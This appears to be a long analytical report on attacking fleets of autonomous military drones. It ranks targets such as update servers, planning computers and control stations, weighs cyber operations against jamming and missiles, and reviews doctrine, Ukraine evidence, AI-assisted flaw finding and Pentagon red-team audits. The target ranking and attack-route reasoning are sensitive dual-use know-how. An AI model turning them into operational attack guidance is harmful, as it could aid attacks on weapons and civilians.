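If the example fleet's 1,000 drones formed one mesh, with four links per drone, a small change in *T* near the threshold would greatly change how far an infection spreads. Newman's equations give an average outbreak of three drones, including the first, when the chance of infection per link is 20%, and 13 drones when it is 30%. At 40%, one infected drone has about a 54% chance of starting a large outbreak, which would reach about 540 drones. At 50%, a large outbreak would reach about 850.

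The 2014 review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* confirms that Newman's threshold is exact for networks without loops but notes that his method fails in some other respects. When drones link only to those nearby, the links form loops, which tend to slow an infection because more of an infected drone's neighbours already have the code. On a large square grid, the loops raise the threshold from one third to one half.

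The model also does not capture how much more alike drones can be than people. People vary in how easily they catch a disease, and *T* averages over these differences. In a fleet of identical drones, an exploit that can spread from one drone to its neighbour can probably spread to the next one as well, so *T* is likely to be close to either zero or one. The value depends mostly on what the links carry. An exploit has fewer ways to spread over a link that carries only short position reports than over one that drones use to exchange software or new target descriptions.

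*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of attacks on unmanned aircraft, describes Maldrone, a program that let a remote hijacker take control of a type of small drone. According to the survey, such a virus could devastate a network if it infected even one drone. But the mesh calculation assumes code that also copies itself from one drone to the next, which is harder to achieve than taking over a single drone.

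The choice between a star and a mesh therefore affects where an attacker would start. In a star, code from an infected drone must pass through the control station to reach another drone. The owner can inspect traffic there, but an intruder who gets into the station can reach all 50 drones directly. In a mesh, the attacker can start with whichever drone is easiest to infect, perhaps one at the edge of the formation or one that crashed and was repaired.

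### What Chinese military writers would attack

Chinese military writers have published a good deal about which parts of an enemy's network to attack. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study for the American research organisation RAND, draws on Chinese textbooks, journals and defence white papers. These describe modern war as a contest between "operational systems", the linked sensors, headquarters, weapons and support services that each side fights with. In "system destruction warfare", as the Chinese call it, an army can win by paralysing the enemy's system without first annihilating its troops.

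An enemy would generally attack the flow of information first. Chinese writers want to hit important data links and network sites, above all the links that give commanders an up-to-date picture of the battle. Weapons and headquarters that lose these links become "information isolated" and stop working together.

The next targets are the enemy's essential capabilities, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower, followed by the physical networks that support them. Engstrom points out that attacking a whole network could take many precise strikes across a broad battlefield. Finally, Chinese writers want to disrupt the enemy's timing. For example, if a weapon fails just before it receives its order to attack, the enemy has to notice the problem, find a replacement and start the process again.

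An autonomous weapon is less vulnerable to that last method because it searches, decides and attacks without waiting for orders between those steps. Isolating it from information may also fail if it already carries everything it needs. Engstrom's sources deal mainly with forces that depend on a constant exchange of data.

More recent accounts give slightly different orders of attack. *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), from the US Army's training command (TRADOC), predicts that Chinese forces would first disable command systems, then high-tech weapons, then support systems, and finally attack morale. It also says they see the information network as an army's central nervous system. This order need not contradict Engstrom, since much of the information goes to command posts.

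Two experts who testified before a US congressional commission on China also rank networks among the top targets. Dahm (2024), in *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*, expects China to begin operations against an American intervention with overwhelming physical and non-physical strikes on US and allied command and sensor networks. According to Cheng (2022), Chinese writers consider these networks essential targets because they see the American armed forces and economy as thoroughly networked.

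Chinese articles about stopping drones are closer to the case of the example fleet. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, summarises several from 2023 and 2024. The articles list network intrusion, jamming and deception as ways to interfere with a swarm's navigation, remote control and other onboard systems. They list control stations, launch sites ("drone nests") and relay stations as targets for physical destruction, so they treat the hub mainly as a target for bombing rather than hacking.

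One of the articles orders the attacks by the swarm's distance from its target, so the order depends more on what the defenders can reach at each stage than on the value of what they attack. While the swarm is more than 200 kilometres away, the defenders look for its launch platforms and control stations and fire long-range artillery at the launch sites. Between 200 and 50 kilometres, they jam or deceive the links among the drones and between the drones and their stations, and fire air-defence missiles. Within 50 kilometres, they rely on lasers, microwave weapons, guns and armed drones, and over the last five kilometres they add smoke and decoys.

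This approach works only if the swarm needs to communicate. Another article says that a swarm whose communications are blocked is "limited or even useless". That may be true of drones that have to coordinate an attack, but not of drones that each search an area alone.

Chinese plans for China's own drones also rely on hubs. A 2022 article that Ditter discusses describes a hypothetical landing operation in which helicopters, ships, drones and underwater craft send everything they detect to one command ship, which combines the data. The Chinese navy would gain the advantages of central control, but the command ship would be an obvious target. A 2023 article from a Chinese naval academy proposes using drones to jam Taiwan's radars and paralyse its command communications before the assault forces arrive.

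Published Chinese thinking on military AI is less specific about targets. Wang (2025), in the *South China Morning Post*, reports a forecast in the Chinese military's newspaper that fighting between swarms and their opponents will become a battle of algorithms. If so, the software and the data behind it will become more important targets. But a planner can't tell from such a forecast whether to begin with the update server, the planning computers or the drones.

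### Russian and American doctrine

Russian military writers use the phrase "disorganisation of command and control" for a combined attack on headquarters, communications and sensors. The idea goes back to the Soviet army, which planned to combine jamming with artillery and air strikes so that NATO commanders could not direct their forces in time. The most urgent targets were the systems that controlled nuclear weapons, followed by command posts, communications centres and radars. In this tradition, a cyber operation is one more way to disorganise the enemy, and officers have no particular reason to prefer it if artillery would be enough.

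Russian planners try to slow and confuse enemy commanders, whereas the Chinese planners in Engstrom's account try to break the connections that make the enemy's forces a system. The two aims often lead to the same targets. They diverge for autonomous weapons, because confusing commanders has little effect on a drone that no longer takes orders from them, although it can still delay the next launch.

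Under American doctrine, the choice of first target depends on the commander's objective. The US military's joint manual on targeting, JP 3-60, tells planners to start with that objective, study the enemy as a set of connected systems and look for "high-payoff targets", whose loss would most help the attacker succeed. If the objective is to protect a port from the example fleet tonight, the control stations and launch sites might qualify. If it is to keep the fleet out of action for a month, the update server might be a better choice.

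Plans for particular kinds of war are more definite. The Pentagon's Air-Sea Battle concept, described publicly in 2013, was meant for an opponent that uses long-range missiles to keep American forces away. Under it, American forces would disrupt the enemy's command and sensor networks, destroy the launchers, and defeat the weapons the enemy still managed to fire. John Warden, the air force colonel whose ideas shaped the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, went further. He pictured an enemy as five rings, with the leadership in the centre and the troops in the field on the outside, and wanted to attack the centre directly.

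According to Engstrom, Chinese writers concluded from the US-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 that an army can lose a war while much of it is still intact. Because the Chinese were partly learning from the Americans, the similarity between their target lists is weak evidence that either list is right.

Published doctrine is also weak evidence of what anyone would do in a war. Engstrom says that many of the Chinese systems in the study were aspirations and that officers were still debating the theory. The articles in Ditter's study include proposals and computer simulations by engineers, who don't choose targets. TRADOC wrote its description so that American soldiers could practise against a realistic opponent, so it had reason to simplify. Governments keep their actual target lists secret.

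Access may matter more than doctrine. A cyber unit that has spent two years trying to enter an update server, but has only got into a contractor's maintenance laptops, will probably use the laptops. Still, the published texts show that Chinese, Russian and American officers learn to look for the connections between weapons before they look at the weapons. At least some of them would very likely apply that habit to a fleet of autonomous drones.

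### A ranking for the example fleet

The arithmetic and the doctrine both give an attacker reason to target hubs, but different ones. Military writers concentrate on the command posts, sensors and communications that an army uses during the battle. With a fleet of identical autonomous drones, the computers that prepare them before the battle are probably more valuable targets. The ranking below assumes an attacker who has months to prepare and wants to disable or misdirect as many drones as possible.

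| Rank | Target | Drones within reach | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update server | 1,000 | Probably well guarded, and useful only if drones install what it sends |
| 2 | Mission-planning computers | All the drones they prepare | Access has to come before the launch |
| 3 | Control stations | 50 each | Drones already in flight may carry on |
| 4 | Suppliers of shared parts | Up to 1,000 | May take years |
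| 5 | Links between drones | From one to 1,000 | Code has to pass from drone to drone |
| 6 | A single drone | 1 | Very small direct gain |

The update server comes first because it reaches 20 times as many drones as a control station. An attacker who wants to affect the most drones should prefer the server unless the chance of breaking into a station is more than 20 times as high. For example, if that chance is 20%, the server is the better target as long as the chance of breaking into it is above 1%. The server's advantage would shrink if the stations all ran the same software, because one exploit might then work on several of them.

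Mission-planning computers are higher-priority targets than control stations because the drones are autonomous. A drone given a false search area or target description will keep using it after losing contact. For remotely piloted drones the order would be reversed, since a pilot can ignore a bad plan but can't fly without a control station.

Control stations are still worth attacking. They are closer to the enemy than the server, their radio signals may reveal their location, and they are the only means of recalling a drone that has gone wrong. The 2025 survey of attacks on unmanned aircraft notes that interfering with a dispatch system, the software that assigns drones their tasks, can change the behaviour of every drone on the network. If the example fleet's stations assign tasks in flight, an intruder there could change the drones' behaviour as well as cut the connection.

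Suppliers rank fourth because compromising them takes time. An attacker who started years ago may already have access through a supplier, but one who starts when the war does will probably gain more by attacking the server. Suppliers could arguably rank first, since a flaw in a common chip might affect other fleets as well.

The links between drones are hard to rank as targets. As long as the drones rarely communicate with one another, an attacker would gain little from the links. If the owner joined all 1,000 drones in a mesh that also carried software, the links could become nearly as valuable to an attacker as the update server, and the attack could start at any of the drones.

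An attacker with only a few days to prepare would have to change the order of targets. The update server might not send an update in that time, and breaking into it could take longer than the battle. Control stations and links would come first, and the attacker would have to compare hacking them with jamming the links or shelling the stations.

A single drone is the least valuable target, but it may well be the first one attacked, because an attacker may need to study a wreck, as the investigators did at Zaporizhzhia, to find a flaw that gives access to the other 999.

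## When a cyber operation is chosen over jamming or a missile

An army that wants to hack an enemy's update server may still have better uses for its time and money. In 2011 the United States considered hacking Libya's air defences before NATO began to enforce a no-fly zone there, but it fired cruise missiles instead (Schulze, *Cyber in War*, 2020). US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had no malicious software that suited Libya's old equipment and too little time to write any. Planners doubted that a hack would keep the radars off for long enough, and they did not want to reveal expensive methods while fighting a weak opponent. The Obama administration also worried about setting an example that Russia and China could follow. The missiles were ready and could destroy the radars.

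### The steps of a cyber operation

A cyber operation against a weapon has about six steps. The attacker learns how the system works, finds a flaw, gets in, stays in, acts, and checks whether the action worked. A failure at any step can waste all the work before it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the operation succeeds about 26% of the time.

Learning how the target system works can take longer than the rest of a cyber operation. Russian hackers worked for 19 months before they cut off electricity in western Ukraine in December 2015. According to *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021), they needed about five months to reach the systems that control the grid and another 14 to learn how to operate them. An attacker who wants to misdirect drones would also have to learn how the drones store their targets, how they check new software, and what their operators see when something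 goes wrong.

The attacker also needs a flaw in the software version the enemy is running. Maschmeyer points out that a spy can blackmail somebody or force open a door, but a hacker can't use force to make a failed exploit work. The owner may even remove the flaw by accident in an update meant for something else.

Attackers often get in without a sophisticated exploit. *Racing the Patch*, a study of 60 state hacking campaigns between January 2024 and July 2025, found that attackers first got in by deceiving people in 40% of them, by using flaws that were already public in 13.3%, and by using flaws the software's makers did not yet know about in only 8.3%, or five campaigns. These figures describe state hacking in general. The shares may be different for weapons, since a drone has no staff of its own to deceive, but attackers could still deceive employees of its manufacturer.

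An intruder has to stay hidden after breaking in, and each additional computer they enter gives defenders another chance to spot them. In the same study, intruders who used tools already installed on the victim's computers went undetected longest, at 156 days. Defenders caught attacks through previously unknown flaws fastest, after 42 days. Exploiting an unknown flaw may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who needs to keep access for a year.

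Attackers can get the attack itself wrong even after long preparation. Hackers spent 31 months preparing for a second attack on Ukraine's power grid, in 2016. Part of the attack failed because they had not noticed that the equipment reversed network addresses.

The last step is to check whether the attack worked. After an artillery strike, a reconnaissance drone can photograph the crater, but an attacker who has altered the example fleet's software may not know until the next raid, when it's too late to try something else. Schulze adds that a disabled system may recover sooner than the attacker expects, which endangers every part of the battle plan that depends on it staying disabled.

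### Long-held access and ready-made tools

Some cyber operations skip much of this work at the time of the attack. The researcher Daniel Moore distinguishes "presence-based" operations, in which attackers get into a network, stay there quietly and act later, from "event-based" ones, in which they use a finished tool on a target at once, much as a soldier fires a weapon. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, Russia's recent operations in Ukraine have been event-based, using small, ready-to-use tools that contain only what is needed to disrupt the target and nothing for long-term spying.

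In a presence-based operation against the example fleet, attackers might spend a year inside the update server. An event-based operation might use a transmitter near the front to crash the flight computers of approaching drones by sending a message their software can't handle. Specialists would have found the flaw and built the tool beforehand, so the transmitter's crew would need to know no more about software than a jammer's crew.

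Schulze doubts that many such tools will suit troops in the field, who need equipment that works reliably and repeatedly. A device that stops roadside bombs triggered by one model of phone is worth much less than one that works against all phones. But a specialised tool is best suited to a target like a fleet of 1,000 identical drones, because it could work against every one of them.

### How the three means compare

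Jamming and physical attack also need preparation, but most of it is not specific to one target. An army can train a jammer crew or stockpile missiles without knowing whom it will fight. The table gives typical values for an attack on a fleet of drones.

| | Cyber operation | Jamming | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Often months or years, unless a tool or access already exists | Minutes to days once the transmitter is available | Hours to days once somebody has found the target |
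| Cost | High before the first use, then low for each extra drone | Transmitters, power and crews | Roughly the same for each shot |
| Reach | Anywhere the attacker has a route in | Radio range | Range of the gun, missile or aircraft |
| Certainty | Low, and hard to check | High if the drone needs the signal, none if it does not | High after a hit, and usually visible |
| Reversibility | Often reversible | Ends when the transmitter stops | Lasting damage |
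| Reuse | Until the owner repairs the flaw | Until the drones stop needing the signal | As long as ammunition lasts |

Reversibility is an advantage if the target belongs to a company in a neutral country or if civilians also depend on it, but it is mostly a drawback when the target is an enemy weapon. Schulze thinks a commander in doubt will prefer to permanently destroy a military target, since an enemy who can recover may be fighting again within hours.

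The long reach of cyber operations is a greater advantage in peacetime than in war. A cyber operation can affect a computer 2,000 kilometres away without putting a pilot at risk, but an army that is already firing long-range missiles can often hit the building that houses it.

Armies rarely combine these methods, though in theory they could. An army might, for example, disable a radar with a hack just before aircraft arrive, as Israel reportedly did in Syria in 2007. Schulze cites a study that recorded 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 physical operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, only a few of which happened at the same time. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) likewise finds that countries mostly use cyber and conventional operations independently, because the two are hard to coordinate and serve different political purposes.

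### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer has a more general explanation for why cyber operations disappoint. An attacker wants speed (a short time between starting work and seeing an effect), intensity (severe damage to many targets) and control over the hacked system and the consequences, but improving one of these usually worsens the others. Attackers who hurry learn less about the system and make more mistakes. Those who attack more computers are more likely to be discovered. Confining the damage to the intended targets takes extra time and tends to reduce the damage.

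The evidence comes from interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and technical reports on five operations attributed to Russian state hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Problem for the attackers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off power to 230,000 people | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
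| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut off power in part of Kyiv | Staff restored power in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Affected about 200 targets | Too small to matter, and most victims were in Russia |

NotPetya is the most relevant to drones because it came through an update server. The hackers got into the server of a Ukrainian accounting-software company and hid a destructive program in its updates, which customers' computers installed automatically. The attack cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its GDP that year, and Maschmeyer counts it as the only one of the five that measurably affected the balance of power. But the hackers lost control of the program, and the United States later imposed sanctions on Russia and charged six Russian officers.

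An attacker who used the same route against the example fleet might keep more control over the damage, because malicious code written for a drone's flight computer won't run on an accountant's laptop. The code could still spread to civilian drones that use the same parts, or make armed drones crash in places the attacker didn't intend.

Five operations can illustrate the trade-off but are too few to establish how strong it is. Maschmeyer attributes four of them to the same group of hackers, and none was aimed at weapons. Maschmeyer also set a high standard for success, asking whether each operation advanced Russia's political goals or shifted the balance of power. Grounding 1,000 drones for one night would probably not meet that standard, even if it saved a port.

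Healey (2022) objects that the theory ignores several key factors in judging how useful cyber operations can be. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that every operation that relies on secretly exploiting a system faces the trade-off, whatever the setting. Cyber operations therefore become less attractive as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. This is a bigger problem for a commander who wants to stop a raid tonight than for one who has a year to prepare.

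Some of the slowness may also come from bureaucracy. Another War on the Rocks article applies Maschmeyer's trade-off to US Cyber Command, whose operations can take weeks or months even when a crisis requires action within hours. It attributes the delays to an organisational structure inherited from the National Security Agency, which was built for patient spying. If that's right, armies could speed up some operations by reorganising, without new technology.

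### How long an exploit lasts

An army can't stockpile exploits the way it stockpiles missiles. A Tomahawk cruise missile has an expected shelf life of 30 years, but an exploit may stop working next week, without the attacker knowing, if the owner repairs the flaw, replaces a part or changes a setting. Using the exploit can also show the owner what to fix. Schulze, citing the political scientist Max Smeets, adds that the damage is often temporary, so an attacker has to keep spending to keep a target shut down.

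The attacker therefore has to choose between using an exploit now and saving it for a more important day. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, give a formula for this choice. The attacker sets a threshold and uses the exploit only when the stakes are at least that high. The exploit is then worth

**V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]**

Here *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and *G* is the average gain when they do. *P*, which Axelrod and Iliev call persistence, is the chance that an unused exploit still works in the next period. *S*, or stealth, is the chance that it still works after use. *w* is what a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain today. (The capital letters *P* and *S* are not the *p* and *s* of the earlier formula for expected gain.)

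Suppose that disabling the example fleet is worth $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million, $16 million or $32 million in any month, with equal probability. The value is high in months when the enemy is planning an offensive. An exploit has a 90% chance of lasting another month if it is unused and a 45% chance if it is used, and *w* is 0.9. The exploit is worth $17.6 million if the attacker uses it every month until it stops working, and $24.6 million if they use it only in months when disabling the fleet is worth at least $16 million.

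Now suppose the owner repairs flaws much faster, so that an unused exploit has only a 10% chance of lasting a month and a used one has a 5% chance. The exploit's value falls to at most $11 million, which the attacker gets by using it immediately, even in a quiet month. Faster repair therefore makes each exploit less valuable but also gives the attacker a reason to use it sooner.

How long an exploit keeps working varies a great deal. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which other people independently found only 3% to 5% of the known flaws in two web browsers within three years, so an unused exploit could last a long time. They also cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks through unknown flaws. Both figures are more than ten years old and come from ordinary computers. A drone in a warehouse that misses its updates could stay vulnerable for longer, while one whose makers rewrite the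 software every few weeks could lose a flaw without anyone having noticed it.

### What the war in Ukraine suggests

Russia carried out 3,654 missile strikes and about 50 destructive cyberattacks in the first four months of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022). Bateman judges that physical attacks did many times more damage than cyberattacks to almost every kind of target that Russia hit with both.

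The cyberattacks also declined quickly. Microsoft recorded destructive attacks on 22 Ukrainian organisations in the first week, about three a week over the next five weeks, and one a week by mid-April. Bateman thinks this was partly because Russia lacked the capacity to keep going. It could draw on huge Soviet stocks of shells, but its hackers had to keep finding new ways into Ukrainian networks.

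Bateman found no publicly known case of Russian hackers disabling military equipment in the field. Russian forces countered Ukrainian drones by jamming their signals or tracing the signals to the operators. Field researchers heard no reports of Russians hacking the drones or their control software.

This is good evidence that jamming and missiles were more useful to Russia than hacking in 2022, but weaker evidence about a future war between networked fleets. Ukraine began the war with mostly Soviet-era equipment, much of which presumably had little or no network connection, so hackers had less to attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), which published Bateman's paper, warns that conclusions from Ukraine rest on a single unfinished war and that attackers keep learning.

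Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well hacking has worked in Ukraine, because Ukraine has reasons to hide its losses and security companies have reasons to advertise their successes. Governments say little about what they expect from hacking even in peacetime, and Skingsley (2023), in *Offensive cyber operations*, notes that until recently this made it hard to understand how useful they thought it was. Bateman assumes that hidden operations were not vastly more effective than the known ones. He reasons that researchers documented the effects of Russian jamming in detail, although Ukraine would have preferred to keep them quiet, and would probably have heard about widespread hacking of weapons too.

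The comparison with jamming is imperfect because pilots notice when their video feed turns to static, whereas good sabotage looks like a faulty part. A few successful cyber operations against weapons could have stayed hidden, even from the weapons' owners, though a large campaign would have been much harder to hide.

In 2024 Pedersen and Jacobsen found that cyber operations are useful in war only in two narrow windows, one of which is the start of the fighting. They are useful then, according to Schulze, because attackers have surprise on their side and a full stock of unused exploits. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* finds no meaningful battlefield effect from cyber operations in recent conflicts, including the one between Israel and Iran, although some of the countries involved are among the world's most capable at hacking. Kerttunen, in *Military Cyber Capabilities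 in War and Society*, concludes that few countries can support combat with cyber tools.

Together, these studies provide strong evidence that hacking rarely replaces firepower in a war. They provide much less evidence on whether hacking can stop a particular fleet with a specific flaw.

### What AI changes

Most of this research describes a time when people did nearly all the work of finding flaws, but AI systems now do much of it. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search that cost less than $20,000.

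AI systems can also carry out longer parts of an attack. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the same model on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the testers estimated a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so a real one would have been harder. But newer models have come out since, so the result is better read as a minimum.

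For the example fleet, AI would speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and moving between connected computers. It could also shorten the learning stage, for instance by explaining code copied from a wrecked drone. It would help much less with physical obstacles. Someone still has to obtain the wreck. If the planning computers are not connected to anything, someone has to carry the malicious code in or wait for a technician to do so unknowingly. An intruder who reaches the update server quickly still has to wait for the next update. An attacker who wants to be sure that an exploit works has to test it on a real drone, which may be the hardest thing to get.

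The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid shows how much these other steps can matter. If AI had cut the first five months of work to a week, the hackers would still have needed 14 months to learn how to run the equipment, and the operation would have been about a quarter shorter. Only five of the 60 campaigns in *Racing the Patch* started with an unknown flaw, so making such flaws easier to obtain would have done little for the other 55. But attackers may use unknown flaws more often as they become easier to obtain, and AI can also help to deceive people.

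Lower costs help the attacker less than better odds. In the original example, halving the $2 million cost would raise the expected gain from $3 million to $4 million, while doubling the 20% chance of success would raise it to $8 million. But cheaper operations let an army try several routes at once, which improves the odds that one works.

The owner can run the same tools, so which side gains more depends partly on how quickly each can act on the flaws it finds. An attacker needs one working exploit, while the owner has to write a fix, test it and install it on 1,000 drones, some of them in crates near the front. If finding flaws takes hours but updating the fleet takes two months, AI helps the attacker more. If the owner can update the whole fleet in a day, most exploits will stop working before anyone can use them, and attackers will look for flaws that an update can't fix, such as those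 in chips.

### When jamming stops working

Jamming is usually the easiest of the three means to use against drones, so cyber operations are most attractive where jamming fails. In the same example, the cyber operation costs $2 million and disables 100 drones on average, each of which would have done $50,000 of damage if it got through. If the defenders already have jammers that stop 80% of drones, only 20 of those 100 would have got through, so the operation prevents $1 million of damage. If the jammers stop only 10%, it prevents $4.5 million. The operation is worth its cost when the jammers stop less than 60% of drones.

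Drones that steer by camera, trail a fibre-optic cable or fly without antennas lower the figure. If a drone receives no radio signals, event-based tools that work by radio fail too. The attacker then can't wait for the drones at the front and has to get into an update server, a planning computer or a supplier, probably months earlier.

Suppliers are especially attractive targets because their products are supposed to be inside the weapon. NotPetya's victims had no reason to suspect an update from their own accounting software, but the company that made it had not installed security updates on its server since 2013. A small firm that makes camera software for drones may be much easier to hack than the army that buys and installs its code.

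Defenders can also respond to unjammable drones with more guns, nets and interceptors, or by bombing the places where the enemy builds and launches them, so this shift doesn't automatically favour hackers. Those methods work whatever software the drone runs. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* predicts that once a major war begins, commanders will prefer the certainty of precision strikes to uncertain effects in cyberspace. Much of the effort once spent on jamming will therefore probably go into shooting drones down, and some into attacking them before they launch.

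### Which means comes first

A third War on the Rocks article takes the middle position that commanders use cyber operations when these are more available or more effective than the alternatives. Against a fleet of drones, that depends mainly on how much time the attacker has and what the drones need in flight.

If the example fleet attacks a port tonight, the defenders should jam any drones that need radio or satellite signals, and keep their guns and interceptors ready. A cyber operation is worth trying only if someone already has access or a tested tool.

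An attacker with a week's warning usually turns to physical attack first, because control stations and launch sites are fixed or slow-moving and the attacker can see afterwards whether a missile has hit them. A hack is the better choice if these targets are out of range, are surrounded by civilians, or depend on a company in a country that is not at war.

An attacker would choose a cyber operation first when it has months or years to carry it out, the fleet is large and uniform, and the drones are hard to jam. Compromising the update server or a supplier could affect more drones than all the missiles the attacker could afford. An army that mainly wants to know where the drones will go would also choose a cyber operation, because jamming or destroying drones doesn't reveal their mission plans.

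## What security tests of weapons have found

Outsiders can't easily estimate an attacker's chance of breaking into a weapon. The best public evidence comes from red teams, testers who attack their own side's systems as an enemy would. The United States publishes summaries of these tests because Congress requires regular reports on how the country's weapons perform.

### The 2018 audit

The best-known account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, wrote for a Senate committee. GAO read reports of security tests that the Pentagon had run on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. It also interviewed testers, National Security Agency officials and staff from nine weapons programmes, which it chose for variety rather than at random. The audit covered major programmes, which cost at least $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy, and concentrated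 on weapons still in development. GAO left out the weapons' names and kept some examples vague, so outsiders can't check individual cases.

Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. A two-person team got into one weapon in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up passwords on the internet, because the programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords. A Pentagon test official told the auditors that such times are a poor measure of security, since an enemy with months to work won't care whether getting a password takes hours or days.

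Once inside, the testers could often extend their access until they controlled part or all of the system. One team watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate what the system did. Another showed users a message to insert two quarters to continue. A third copied 100 gigabytes of data. In some cases a simple scan shut down parts of the system, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after scanning. Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, though not people with a login or physical access.

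Some programmes had not fixed flaws they already knew about. One programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control of the weapon. Officials said they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it out of the weapon. In another test, the red team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had reported.

Repairs can also be slow for good reasons. One programme's staff were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months because a change to one component can cause problems in others.

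GAO describes several intrusions that operators missed, though it gives no overall detection rate. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". A third temporarily disabled a system by rebooting it, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On one weapon the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. Other systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that the operators didn't read.

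Operators who knew about an attack sometimes couldn't stop it. In one test they tried to block the intruders, who easily got around the block. In another they needed outside help to restore the weapon.

These results weaken the argument that a person at the controls would notice a hijacking. The people in these tests had working screens and still missed intruders. An intruder who only reads mission plans or changes a few coordinates is even harder to notice.

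### How realistic the tests were

Many programme officials, including some whose weapons had never had a security test, told GAO that their weapons were secure and pointed to the protections they had installed. Some officials whose weapons had been tested questioned how realistic the tests were. They objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have, and had asked the programme office for details of the design.

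Test organisations and National Security Agency officials rejected this. They said real enemies don't have the testers' deadlines and small budgets, and the extra information helps to make up for those limits. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team got only 41 hours with the system. The testers generally used simple to moderately complex methods and looked for the easiest way in rather than trying to list every flaw. They also didn't test for counterfeit parts and generally didn't attack industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack.

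The limits don't all bias the results in the same direction.

| Feature of the tests | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Testers had days or weeks | Understates what an enemy could find in months |
| Testers used simple or moderate methods | Understates what a capable state could do |
| Some networks and parts were off-limits | Understates the number of routes in |
| Testers received design details and access | Overstates how fast an enemy would get in, unless spies already have the designs |
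| Testers could approach the weapon safely | Overstates the wartime danger from routes that need physical access |
| Weapons were still in development | Overstates the danger if the owner fixes the flaws before using the weapon |
| Some outside connections were missing or simulated | Could bias the result either way |

The officials' objection casts much more doubt on how quickly the testers broke in than on the flaws they found. A team that starts with design documents can skip much of the learning stage that slowed the attackers of Ukraine's power grid, but an enemy can look up a default password without inside information.

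### Results since 2018

In fiscal 2018, DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, still found mission-critical flaws, but its red teams more often had trouble getting into networks or staying there. It estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers were. A year later, its *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the hackers of hostile states. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that shortages of people and equipment still limited its ability to imitate such hackers.

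In fiscal 2023, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio critically disrupted missions. Any drone with an antenna gives attackers a radio route. According to Bertuca's *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (2025), the office wrote in its next annual report that testers were short of the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies, including AI and cyberattacks.

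The latest figures, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), cover the survivability of 12 systems, meaning how well they withstand enemy action. DOT&E rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of weaknesses against cyberattack. Over the previous nine years it had rated only 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, as survivable. The improvement may be real, but if the underlying rate had stayed at 30%, six or more of 12 systems would still be rated survivable by chance about one year in eight. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and jamming, so these figures don't measure cybersecurity alone.

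DOT&E also ran more than 70 cyber assessments, many of them during military exercises, and its red teams again found it harder to break in and keep their access. This may be because defences have improved or because the red teams have fallen behind real attackers, and DOT&E has reported signs of both.

Some of the testers' methods resembled an attack on a hub. Red teams used access they had gained in one regional command to reach targets in others. DOT&E warned that shared cloud computing concentrates the risks of several missions in one place. Other teams ran nine tests of physical security at military buildings and found weaknesses at several sites that would let an intruder reach the computers inside. Keeping planning computers off the internet therefore does not protect them from an intruder who can get into the room.

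### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office shrank from 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant, to 30. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and to get weapons to troops faster.

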